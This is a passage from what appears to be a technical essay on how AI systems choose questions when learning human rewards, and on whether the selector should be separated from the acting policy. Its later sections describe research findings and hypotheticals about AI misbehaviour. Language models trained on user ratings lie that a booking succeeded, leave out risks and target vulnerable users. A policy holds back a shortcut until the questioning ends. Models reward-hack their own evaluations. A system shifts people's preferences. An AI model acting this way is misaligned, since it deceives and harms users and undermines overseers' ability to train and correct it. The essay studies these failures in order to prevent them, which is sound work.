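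In larger environments, the gap can disappear. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies environments in which $d$ known features determine both the rewards and what happens next. Its algorithm explores enough for any number of reward functions in about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The paper also proves that an agent with a known reward needs at least about $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. Apart from the dependence on episode length $H$, exploring without a reward therefore takes no more episodes, because in the worst case an agent with a known reward also has to explore in every direction.

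All these bounds count episodes, not answers from people. As with REGIME, the extra exploration takes machine time, which usually costs less than human answers. Designers whose early questions narrow the possible rewards to a small set can explore afterward with the smaller number of episodes.

### Early experiments on choosing questions

Choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments. A version that asked all its questions at the start of training, tested with simulated answers, also did badly. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early questions hadn't covered. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same volley going forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

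That conclusion seems too broad now. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots to balance the preferences of several teachers. It keeps asking questions during training, but each is about randomly chosen behavior recorded before anyone gave feedback, when the agent was exploring as many different states as it could. In tests, the system came closer than the alternatives to an agent given the true rewards. Choosing the questions by uncertainty instead brought only a modest gain. Early questions may have failed in Christiano and colleagues' experiment because an agent visits so few states early in training.

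An active rule can also help when the recordings are fixed. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* compared choosing questions by disagreement between reward models with choosing them at random, using a simulated running robot. With 50 initial questions and further rounds of 10, disagreement scored 41.6 and random choice scored 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial questions, probably too few to train a useful group of reward models, and with 100, which were enough to learn a good reward model without any selection. The policy doesn't affect the recordings or the rule, so a separated system can also get this gain.

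It's less clear that a separated system can match the method in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022). This method gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where the reward models disagree, so that later questions will be more informative. With 2,500 questions, the success rate at unlocking a door rose from 64% to 80% with the bonus. But the standard deviations across the five runs were 40 percentage points or more, so this is weak evidence of a large gain.

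### Which rewards to label

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, measured more directly what the selector gains by looking at the policy. They started with recordings that had no rewards, chose a limited number of states to label with their true rewards, and treated every other reward as zero or as the lowest possible value. One rule favored states that were common in the recordings. Another favored states that the current policy would visit often, retraining the policy after each new label. A third chose states uniformly at random. With labels for 30% of the states, the average returns in four small environments were:

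| Environment | Common in the recordings | Common under the current policy | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| CliffWalk | −462.5 | −93.0 | −1,274.6 |
| TwoRooms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Looking at the current policy made a large difference in CliffWalk and little or none elsewhere. Uniform choice did best in TwoRooms because the important states lie at a bottleneck that the recordings rarely included. A separated selector could still use the second rule by training its own copy of the policy on the recordings and labels, since the copy would depend only on earlier answers.

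Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the best set of labels. Testing every choice of 25 states out of 50 would require about 126 trillion tests. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, takes 950 tests and came close to the best result. The best sets covered states on the optimal path, nearby states that help an agent recover from a slip, and traps. Adding states greedily is close to choosing them by the value of information, and it requires an evaluator that can report the true return of each trial policy.

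### Active selection for language models

Recent studies of language models disagree about whether choosing the comparisons is worth the effort. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own responses. Their active rule chose the prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Models trained on random pairs beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the actively chosen pairs. The active rule also made each round of training take about 20 times as long.

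The exception was Gemma-2B, a fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless using randomly chosen pairs, some runs collapsed, and its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under one judge. With active selection, its accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that active selection adds little elsewhere because a model's own responses already make good training material. They tested only one active selection rule and no very large models.

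This result favors separation. The active rule relied on the policy's own uncertainty and implied rewards, so a selector that ignores them seems to lose little. But the policy still generated the candidate responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much a selector would lose if they came from elsewhere.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did take them from elsewhere. They collected responses from 30 language models, chose one pair per prompt, and had a large language model judge it. They then used the results to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average on four general tests and 0.290 on a test for reward models:

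| How the pairs were chosen | General tests | Reward model test |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones for training the language model, although they were at least as good for training the reward model. Questions that teach the learner most about the reward can therefore be poor for training the policy. Comparisons between a good and a bad response have fairly predictable answers, so their information gain is low. But Melikidze and colleagues argue that they give a clearer training signal than comparisons between two good responses. On the general tests, 5,000 to 10,000 of these good-versus-bad comparisons worked better than 60,000 random ones.

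The size of the advantage depends on the training method. Random pairs did much better with two other fine-tuning methods, but only when there were many pairs. Oh and colleagues' rule also favored large gaps, but it did not succeed. This may be because responses from a single model differ less in quality than responses from 30 models.

Melikidze and colleagues' best selection rule uses only earlier judgments and responses from other models, so the model in training can't affect which pairs the rule picks. In this case, separating the selector gives up none of the benefit of active selection.

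### Data that the learner never gets

Erasure, in which an oracle learns only from episodes where nobody reads its answer, discards most of the possible training data. If 1% of episodes are erasures, the oracle gets an average of one training signal per 100 episodes and has a 37% chance of getting none in a given 100. Its estimate of an average would also have ten times the random error it would have if it learned from every episode.

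A higher rate of erasure speeds up learning without hiding more answers in total. If the oracle needs 1,000 signals, people lose 1,000 answers whether the rate is 1% or 10%, but learning takes about 100,000 episodes at 1% and 10,000 at 10%. A low rate therefore makes sense mainly when people need most of the answers right away, or when losing several answers close together would do harm.

Counterfactual questions lose information if the agent can't hear from the person the default policy would have asked. If the default is to ask the mother and the parents agree 80% of the time, the father's answer gives 0.28 bits of information about what she would have said, while asking her would give the full bit.

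Asking about actions that the agent didn't take also gives up information, because people have to judge them without seeing the results. Suppose people can tell which of two actions is better 95% of the time after seeing the results, but only 75% of the time beforehand. An answer given beforehand carries 0.19 bits instead of 0.71, so it takes almost four times as many answers to learn the same amount. More answers won't help if people consistently misjudge what an action leads to.

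The decoupled approval experiments by Uesato and colleagues don't show this loss of information, because their simulated supervisor already knew the task. Their proofs also assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval. Human supervisors who have to guess at consequences may do much worse.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Do earlier answers guide the questions? | Do the questions follow what the policy needs? | Main price |
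|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain rule | Yes | No | Some answers change no decision |
| Value-of-information rule | Yes | Yes | Heavy computation, and rewards affect the choice |
| Fixed list | No | Only as far as designers can foresee | 1,023 questions instead of 10 in the noise-free search |
| Random questions | No | No | About 2,046 questions in the same search |
| Decoupled approval | Yes, through the policy | Yes | People have to foresee consequences |
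| Counterfactual questions | Only if the default policy adapts | Only if the default policy's questions do | The agent has to predict answers it may never hear |
| Erasure in 1% of episodes | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if people ask about what it needs | 99 in 100 episodes give no training signal |

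## The case for letting one agent both ask and act

A designer can avoid many of these drawbacks by letting one agent choose both its questions and its other actions. The agent then needs another reason not to rig the answers. An assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, provides one by scoring the agent on what the person really wants, which no answer can change.

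Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game as a game for two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and share one reward function. The function has a setting $\theta$, such as the plan of a house, that only the human knows at the start. The assistant tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_1, u_1, a_1) + \gamma\, R_\theta(s_2, u_2, a_2) + \gamma^2 R_\theta(s_3, u_3, a_3) + \dots\big]$$

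where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the human's action, $a_t$ is the assistant's action, and $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. An answer can change what the assistant believes about $\theta$, but not $\theta$ itself. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, developed an earlier version with tasks such as sorting email and daily chores in mind.

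### Baking a pie before asking about the filling

On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah used an example to explain the argument of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper he co-wrote. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A single agent can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants, and then add it.

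Shah contrasts this with a system of two modules, one that works out the reward function and another that then maximizes it. Such a system has to guess the filling or wait for Alice before it starts. Alternating between the modules, say ten steps each, doesn't help, because they don't communicate. The acting module doesn't plan for a later answer, so it has no reason to leave a pie unfinished.

A single agent can also weigh the benefit of asking a question against the harm of interrupting. Suppose the right pie earns a reward of 9 and a wrong one earns nothing. If Alice is equally likely to want any of the three pies, guessing earns 3 on average, so the robot should ask unless the interruption reduces the reward by more than 6. If she wants apple 90% of the time, guessing apple earns 8.1 on average, and the robot should ask only if the interruption reduces the reward by less than 0.9.

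Shah gives two more advantages of an assistance agent. A household robot that only tries to learn its owner's preferences might ask where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. An assistance agent leaves that question until the answer affects what it should do, such as when it hears that aliens are about to land. It can also learn by watching, so when it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can get out the mixing bowl right away.

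These examples count against Shah's two-module system more than against separation. Under the four conditions for separation, the policy can know that a selector will ask Alice about the filling at six o'clock, and make the crust in the meantime. A separate selector can also skip questions about aliens by using its own model to calculate the value of information. But it can't ask about a situation the policy has created, such as whether Alice would accept blueberries after the robot drops the last jar of cherries.

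*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* also argues that people who give all their feedback before training do so when they know least about what would help the agent.

### Why the agent can't plan to change its own beliefs

An agent that picks its own questions could still try to ask one that will convince it that its goal is easy. If it reasons correctly, it can't expect this to work. For a question $q$ with possible answers $d$, its average belief in $\theta$ after asking is

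$$\sum_d P(d \mid q)\,P(\theta \mid d, q) = \sum_d P(\theta, d \mid q) = P(\theta \mid q) = P(\theta)$$

The last step holds because the agent chose $q$ using only what it already knew, so the choice gives it no new information about $\theta$. The average is the same for every question, which makes the process unriggable.

The 2019 reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues offers a good test case, in which a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. The robot tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, then asks whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. Suppose half of users want rocks and half want diamonds. A plain question always gets a true answer, but after the suggestive question, 80% of the people who want diamonds also say "rocks".

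| Question and answer model | Users who say "rocks" | Belief in rocks after "rocks" | Belief in rocks after "diamonds" | Average belief in rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Suggestive, correct answer model | 90% | 56% | 0% | 50% |
| Suggestive, answers taken at face value | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Suppose the robot earns 10 for bringing rocks to someone who wants them, 4 for bringing diamonds to someone who wants those, and nothing otherwise. With a correct answer model, the plain question is worth 7 on average and the suggestive one 5.4, so the robot asks the plain one. A robot that takes answers at face value expects 9.4 from the suggestive question and 7 from the plain one. It therefore expects to gain by misleading people, but doing so lowers its true average score from 7 to 5.4.

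Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent with the correct model, unlike a TI-ignoring agent, also benefits from keeping people able to give feedback and from avoiding steps that are hard to undo.

### When the choice of questions doesn't matter

Statisticians call a way of collecting data ignorable if they can analyze the data correctly without modeling how someone chose what to collect. The same idea explains why an assistance agent can choose its questions freely. Its beliefs after $n$ questions are

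$$P(\theta \mid h_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(q_k \mid h_{k-1})\,P(d_k \mid q_k, h_{k-1}, \theta)$$

where $h_k$ is everything it has observed up to round $k$. The factors for choosing questions don't contain $\theta$, so they cancel. Two agents with the same history reach the same beliefs, even if one asked out of curiosity and the other hoped for an easy goal. MacKay's argument that a learner can ignore why it has certain answers rests on the same cancellation.

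The factors no longer cancel if whoever chooses the questions knows something that the learner doesn't. Suppose banker and doctor are equally likely to be the right career, and each parent independently names the right one 80% of the time. A child overhears what both parents think, then formally asks a parent who will say "banker" if either would. A separate learner sees only the formal question and its answer. It hears "banker" 66% of the time, and each time concludes that banker is 80% likely to be right. Its average belief in banker rises from 50% to about 60%, even though it is right about how reliable each parent is.

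The problem arises when a policy picks the questions and a separate learner interprets the answers without the information the policy had. A single agent avoids this because it learns from everything that guided its choice, and a fully separated system does so because its selector uses only the record and outside randomness.

### The expert and the fool

All of this assumes that the answer model is correct. In the gridworld by Everitt and colleagues, the user's rewards for a rock and for a diamond are each +1 or −1 at random. The expert reports both correctly, while the fool reports +1 for both. Suppose the agent can ask one of them and then deliver one rock, one diamond, both or neither, at no cost:

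| How the learner treats the answers | Its own estimate after the expert | Its own estimate after the fool | True score after the expert | True score after the fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both at face value | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Knows who is the fool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thinks both are right 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

The learner in the last row uses Bayes' rule. Before any visits, it expects 0.8 from either of them, because its model gives the fool a 50% chance of disapproving of each item. When it plans with this model, it has no reason to prefer the fool. But if the policy learns by trial and error and its reward is the learner's estimate, it will learn to keep visiting the fool, because those visits yield 1.6.

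A mistaken model of the human can also do harm without any rigging. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options was best. When the robot modeled their learning correctly, its help reduced most of these learners' losses. When the robot assumed that they already chose almost optimally, they could do worse than with no help.

In his exchange with Shah, Armstrong argued that many processes look like a fixed prior with an update rule and are still riggable. In his example, an agent gives cake and death a 50% chance each, then believes whatever the programmer says. If the agent can always get the programmer to say "cake", its average belief in cake after asking is 100%, not the 50% it started with, so the rule can't be correct Bayesian reasoning about a fact that was settled beforehand. Shah claimed only that an agent playing a particular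 assistance game optimally won't rig the learning relative to that game's own prior. Both claims are true, but in practice it is hard to know which kind of process a designer has built.

Designers can use the equation for average beliefs to partly test a learner's answer model. They assign questions to users at random and compare the learner's average conclusion after each question. In the rocks example, the face-value learner averages 50% after the plain question and 90% after the suggestive one, which shows that its answer model is wrong. Equal averages don't show that the model is right, because people who answer by tossing a coin would also produce an average of 50%.

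### An assistance game in Minecraft

Finding the best behavior in an assistance game takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to track the probability of every reward function the person might have. Earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on Minecraft. In it, a human builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. Every correct change to a block earns 1 point and every incorrect change loses 1.

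A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early attempts were wrong. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the house plan and the human's next action, then uses both predictions to search for good moves. Working with a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real people, participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

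The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so the experiment tests how it learns from people's behavior, not how it asks questions. It learned well from corrections. After it built walls too high and saw the human break one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

The training method also removes much of the reason to rig the learning process. The simulator calculates the reward from the real plan, so misleading the human can't make a wrong block count as right. The part of the network that predicts the plan is trained only for accuracy, not to predict houses that are easy to build. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building.

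The main remaining weakness is the simulated human. Models of people as nearly optimal builders finished at least 96% of the house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of real players finished 44%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the assistant for the human study. For language models, they propose that one model play a person with a written task and another judge the result against the task description. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score unless it also fooled the judge.

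### Training language models to ask

Developers have begun to train language models to ask questions during a task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 programming and database tasks and makes three to five necessary details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can ask about these details at any time. A frozen language model checks whether the question targets one of them and returns either a prewritten answer or a note that the question is irrelevant.

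Four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had every detail, but only 4–24% when they had to ask. In a comparison of ten models, GPT-5.5 did best, with 29%.

The benchmark also supports the case for asking during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. A separate selector could recover some of this difference by exploring the database too, since exploring doesn't require maximizing a reward.

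Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. With four gaps, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one. The training improved both the model's questions and its success at the tasks, including in the field it hadn't trained on.

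These rewards give the model no reason to rig its goal because they don't depend on what an answer contains, the answers are fixed in advance, and success at the task isn't part of the training reward. If people decided which questions were useful, the model might gain by leaving a file unread and asking what was in it, which would waste people's time but wouldn't change the goal. Rigging would become possible if an answer could change what counts as success. For example, a programming agent might ask whether it can skip the difficult cases, and if the user agreed, a grader might leave those cases out.

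Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, test whether agents ask about facts that matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a human or simulated operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. For each fact, an optimization program calculates

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x), \ell_1(x)\}$$

where $\ell_0(x)$ and $\ell_1(x)$ are the losses from plan $x$ if the fact is false and if it is true. When $\Delta$ is zero, one plan is best either way and asking can't improve it. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the question has no value.

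The benchmark pairs facts that matter with similar ones that don't. In one task, it matters that the first vehicle must return by 10:00, but not that the second must return by 10:40. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the matching facts that didn't. When they had to ask for the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, versus 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. Shah's argument concerns an optimal agent, and these models are still far from asking only what matters.

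Ask2Decide gives the agent no reason to rig the conversation either, because it scores every plan against facts that the conversation can't change. But it shows how easily simulated people can mislead designers. After a wrong plan, 43% of real operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies.

### When each side is right

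An assistance game requires a fact, $\theta$, for the agent to learn. If two parents disagree about a career and nobody has decided whose opinion counts, the designer has to choose what $\theta$ means before the agent can reason about it. In his exchange with Armstrong, Shah also accepted that assistance games are far from handling people who develop new preferences.

If there is a settled fact, the better design depends on the answer model and on where the agent's training reward comes from. In the rocks example, the true scores are:

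| Who chooses between the plain and suggestive questions | Correct answer model | Answers taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| An agent trained on its own estimated score | 7 | 5.4 |
| An agent trained on the user's true goal | 7 | 7 |
| A coin flip | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| A rule that always asks the plain question | 7 | 7 |

If the answer model is correct, a single agent does as well as the best fixed rule, and it can also ask about the broken jar of cherries, which a rule written in advance may not cover. If the model is wrong, an agent trained on its own estimates seeks out the question that misleads it most and does worse than a coin flip.

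Training on the true goal protects against this, but designers usually know that goal only in simulation. If the simulated users ignore talk of the afterlife and always answer truthfully, both questions earn 7 in training. The agent then has no reason to avoid the suggestive question with real people, who may believe the suggestion.

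## How the policy can still influence what is learned

Under a rule that always selects the plain question about rocks and diamonds, the question never mentions the afterlife, but the policy can still tell users about the afterlife an hour before they hear the question. If the story changes their answers as much as it did inside the question, it will mislead a learner that takes answers at face value just as badly. Taking the choice of questions away from the policy removes only one way it can influence the learned reward function. Each of the four conditions for separation can still fail even if the policy asks no questions.

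### Questions about the policy's own behavior

Many systems choose their questions from a pool of clips of the policy's behavior. The policy therefore affects which clips the selector can choose for the next query, and the answer to that query affects the reward function. This breaks the first condition even if the selector's formula never changes.

Suppose a robot carries coffee over its user's laptop on 1 trip in 100 because that route is quicker. The selector picks 50 random trips to ask people about. The probability that none of them shows the shortcut is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If none does, the reward model has to extrapolate its score for the shortcut from people's answers about other trips.

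| How often the robot takes the shortcut | Chance that 50 random clips miss it | Clips needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 10 | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 trip in 100 | 61% | 299 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |

Rare behavior can escape notice by accident, but a policy can also hold a behavior back deliberately. A policy that maximizes its score one trip at a time would soon take the shortcut on every trip, and the clips would show it, but one that plans beyond the end of the questioning can earn more by waiting. Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 points a trip until someone objects, and the robot makes 100 trips during the questioning and 1,000 afterward. Taking the shortcut from the start earns at most 200 points before the reward function changes, while saving it for later earns 2,000. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models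 can reason explicitly about holding back in training when they know enough about their situation.

A selector can only show people clips that the policy has produced, so a better selector helps only with behavior that is already in the pool. If a shortcut appears in 1 in 100 clips, a pool of 1,000 will almost certainly contain it, and a selector that scores every clip may find it.

Designers can prevent this by getting the clips from a source other than the current policy. REGIME and LEMUR record exploration before there is any reward to maximize, ReQueST generates behavior with a model of the environment, and Melikidze and colleagues took responses from 30 other language models. All of these sources can miss behavior that only the current policy produces.

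### How one bad answer spreads

When an adaptive selector chooses the questions, a policy that influences one answer also influences every later question. Suppose the robot is learning how fast its user wants it to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user prefers 0.7. Just before the first question, the robot brakes hard and makes the user nervous, so the user says that 0.5 is too fast. The selector then searches only below 0.5. The user answers the other nine questions honestly, saying each time that the speed isn't too fast, and the search ends just under 0.5.

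One distorted answer moved the result by 0.2, and the nine honest answers couldn't correct it because they were all about speeds below 0.5. The policy influenced the first answer, which then influenced the later questions. The proof that separation works also fails here, because two policies get the same query in a given round only if all the earlier answers were the same.

A fixed list of questions limits the damage. With 1,023 evenly spaced questions, the user would call 0.5 too fast but accept the speeds just above it, so a learner could detect the inconsistency. An adaptive selector that allows for mistakes can also recover, because a long run of answers pointing to the top of the remaining range is a reason to ask about 0.5 again. Neither method works if the policy can keep the user nervous throughout.

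### Changing the people who answer

A policy can break the second condition by changing people's moods or beliefs between questions. In the best experiments on this, the question is always whether the user gives the model's reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training. In each round, users rated conversations with its latest version, and the ratings then trained the next version. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in several kinds of conversation:

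- A user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- A user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave users who tried it a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
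- A user in a therapy-style chat wanted to return to a destructive habit. The model learned to encourage this.

In the booking case, the rating came from a false belief that the model had created, and in the smoking case, from a mood that resulted from the model's advice. Williams and colleagues admit that the pleasant experience is unrealistic, and all their users were language models. But they found similar behavior when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

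In a follow-up experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy chats were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Good advice gets a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 50% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Giving everyone good advice earns an average approval of 79.4%, and encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it to just 80.2%. The policy therefore earns more reward by targeting them, but the average hardly changes, and a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. In the real experiments, standard tests for flattery and toxic language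 also missed most of the problem.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little in the therapy chats, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The model could still influence its own training after filtering, because the ratings on the remaining conversations came from people it could influence.

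Having someone other than the user rate the conversation further reduces the policy's influence on what is learned. A paid rater who reads the conversation afterward hasn't received the model's advice or waited for its ticket. The model also usually has no information about the rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters tend to share. But outside raters can still believe a false statement, and they may not know what the user wanted.

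Real ratings show some of the same pressure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs or value judgments, or of leading them to act against their own values. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's beliefs, was present in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

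This suggests that a policy trained only on these ratings would get more reward for conversations that carry the risk. It doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behavior, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

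To judge how exposed a system is, designers need to know how often its policy tries to manipulate people and how well the attempts work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India.

Decoupled approval, one of the designs that separate feedback from action, still works when a change of mood raises every score equally, but not when actions are self-aggrandizing. A learner with a correct model of how answers are produced could discount the distorted ones, but designers seldom have such a model. The safest option is to collect the answers before the policy acts.

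### When the policy changes what people want

Collecting answers early assumes that people's early preferences are the right ones to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops the assumption that preferences stay the same. It gives a person a changing mental state $\theta_t$, which determines how they rate what the system does at time $t$. If the system collects each rating at the time of the action, it maximizes

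$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action. The system can raise this sum by changing $\theta_t$.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. With his ordinary views, Bob rates this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it at +100. The ratings add up to zero after two steps and are positive in total from the third step on, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

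The paper proves a general version for simple cases in which the system can permanently move a person from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences allow a higher long-run average rating, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets a good rating now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will show it.

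If the system instead learns Bob's preferences only once, at the start, it scores every later step with $R_{\theta_0}$. This protects Bob from conversion if he starts with ordinary views. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he answered, the system keeps showing him conspiracy material, and if he changes his mind, it has an incentive to change it back. Asking him again later may not help, because the system has kept him in a state where he gives the same answers.

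This also limits what developers can achieve by collecting all the answers before each new round of training. The people who answer for the second version have been using the first, so the first version can affect the second's reward function even if neither can affect its own. To meet the second condition across versions, developers would need answers from before the first release, or from people who haven't used the system.

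Scoring each step with the preferences Bob would have had without the system is a version of the default-policy idea. If he would have lost interest in conspiracy theories on his own, the system stops showing them. The system can't influence which reward function it gets, but it can still gain by changing the person, as the paper's example of Derek shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one and would be miserable. A system that follows the preferences he would have had without it still has a reason to push him into poetry.

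A default policy also leaves the agent with a reason to find out what people would have said, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate its user to do so. If the agent interpreted the answers correctly, they wouldn't bias the learned reward function, but this wouldn't protect the user from being interrogated.

### One network that asks, interprets and acts

The third condition is that the rule for learning from answers must stay fixed. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates to its reward function from its manufacturer and figures out how to write the updates itself. If the policy shares a network with the selector and the learner, training alone can create a milder version of this problem.

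Developers already train networks that both ask questions and act. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains a single model to complete tasks and to decide when to ask the user for clarification and what to ask. Another language model scores the questions. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the starting model's.

A short calculation shows how reward training reaches the questions. Let $\theta$ now stand for the weights of a shared network, $J$ for the policy's expected score, and $p_\theta(q)$ for the probability that the network asks question $q$. One small training step of size $\alpha$ changes the weights by $\alpha \nabla_\theta J$, so the question's log-probability changes by about

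$$\Delta \log p_\theta(q) \approx \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(q)$$

The product is zero if the policy and the selector have separate weights and the score gives the selector's weights no training signal. If they share weights, the product is usually nonzero. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a similar spillover, in which training on a model's final answers changes its written reasoning.

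This spillover could make the questions better or worse. The harm is clearer when training also gives the network credit for its questions. Suppose the network plays the child in the BD world, where the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If it asks the mother with probability $p$, its expected score is $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$. With a standard policy gradient, the average push toward asking the mother is proportional to $9p(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Training will therefore teach the network to ask the mother, even if it started out asking both parents equally often. Developers can remove this direct push by leaving the questions out of the text that earns credit, but the spillover will remain.

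Interpretation is just as vulnerable to the policy's influence. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on its own evaluations of its solutions to reasoning problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that passed the evaluation. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

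Another common shortcut is to reward a model for giving its most frequent answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model toward always giving that answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. It writes three answers and gets a reward of 1 for each that matches the majority. A wrong answer earns an average of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ and a right one earns $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, so training makes the wrong answer even more common.

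Using separate networks prevents this, provided that neither the selector nor the learner gets a training signal from the policy's score. Changing what is rewarded is a partial solution. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards questions that bring out information the assistant didn't already have, and uses a separate, frozen model to evaluate the finished work. A question then gets no extra reward for producing a convenient answer. Leading questions could still be rewarded, because an answer distorted by the question can also contain new information.

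### Knowing when a question is due

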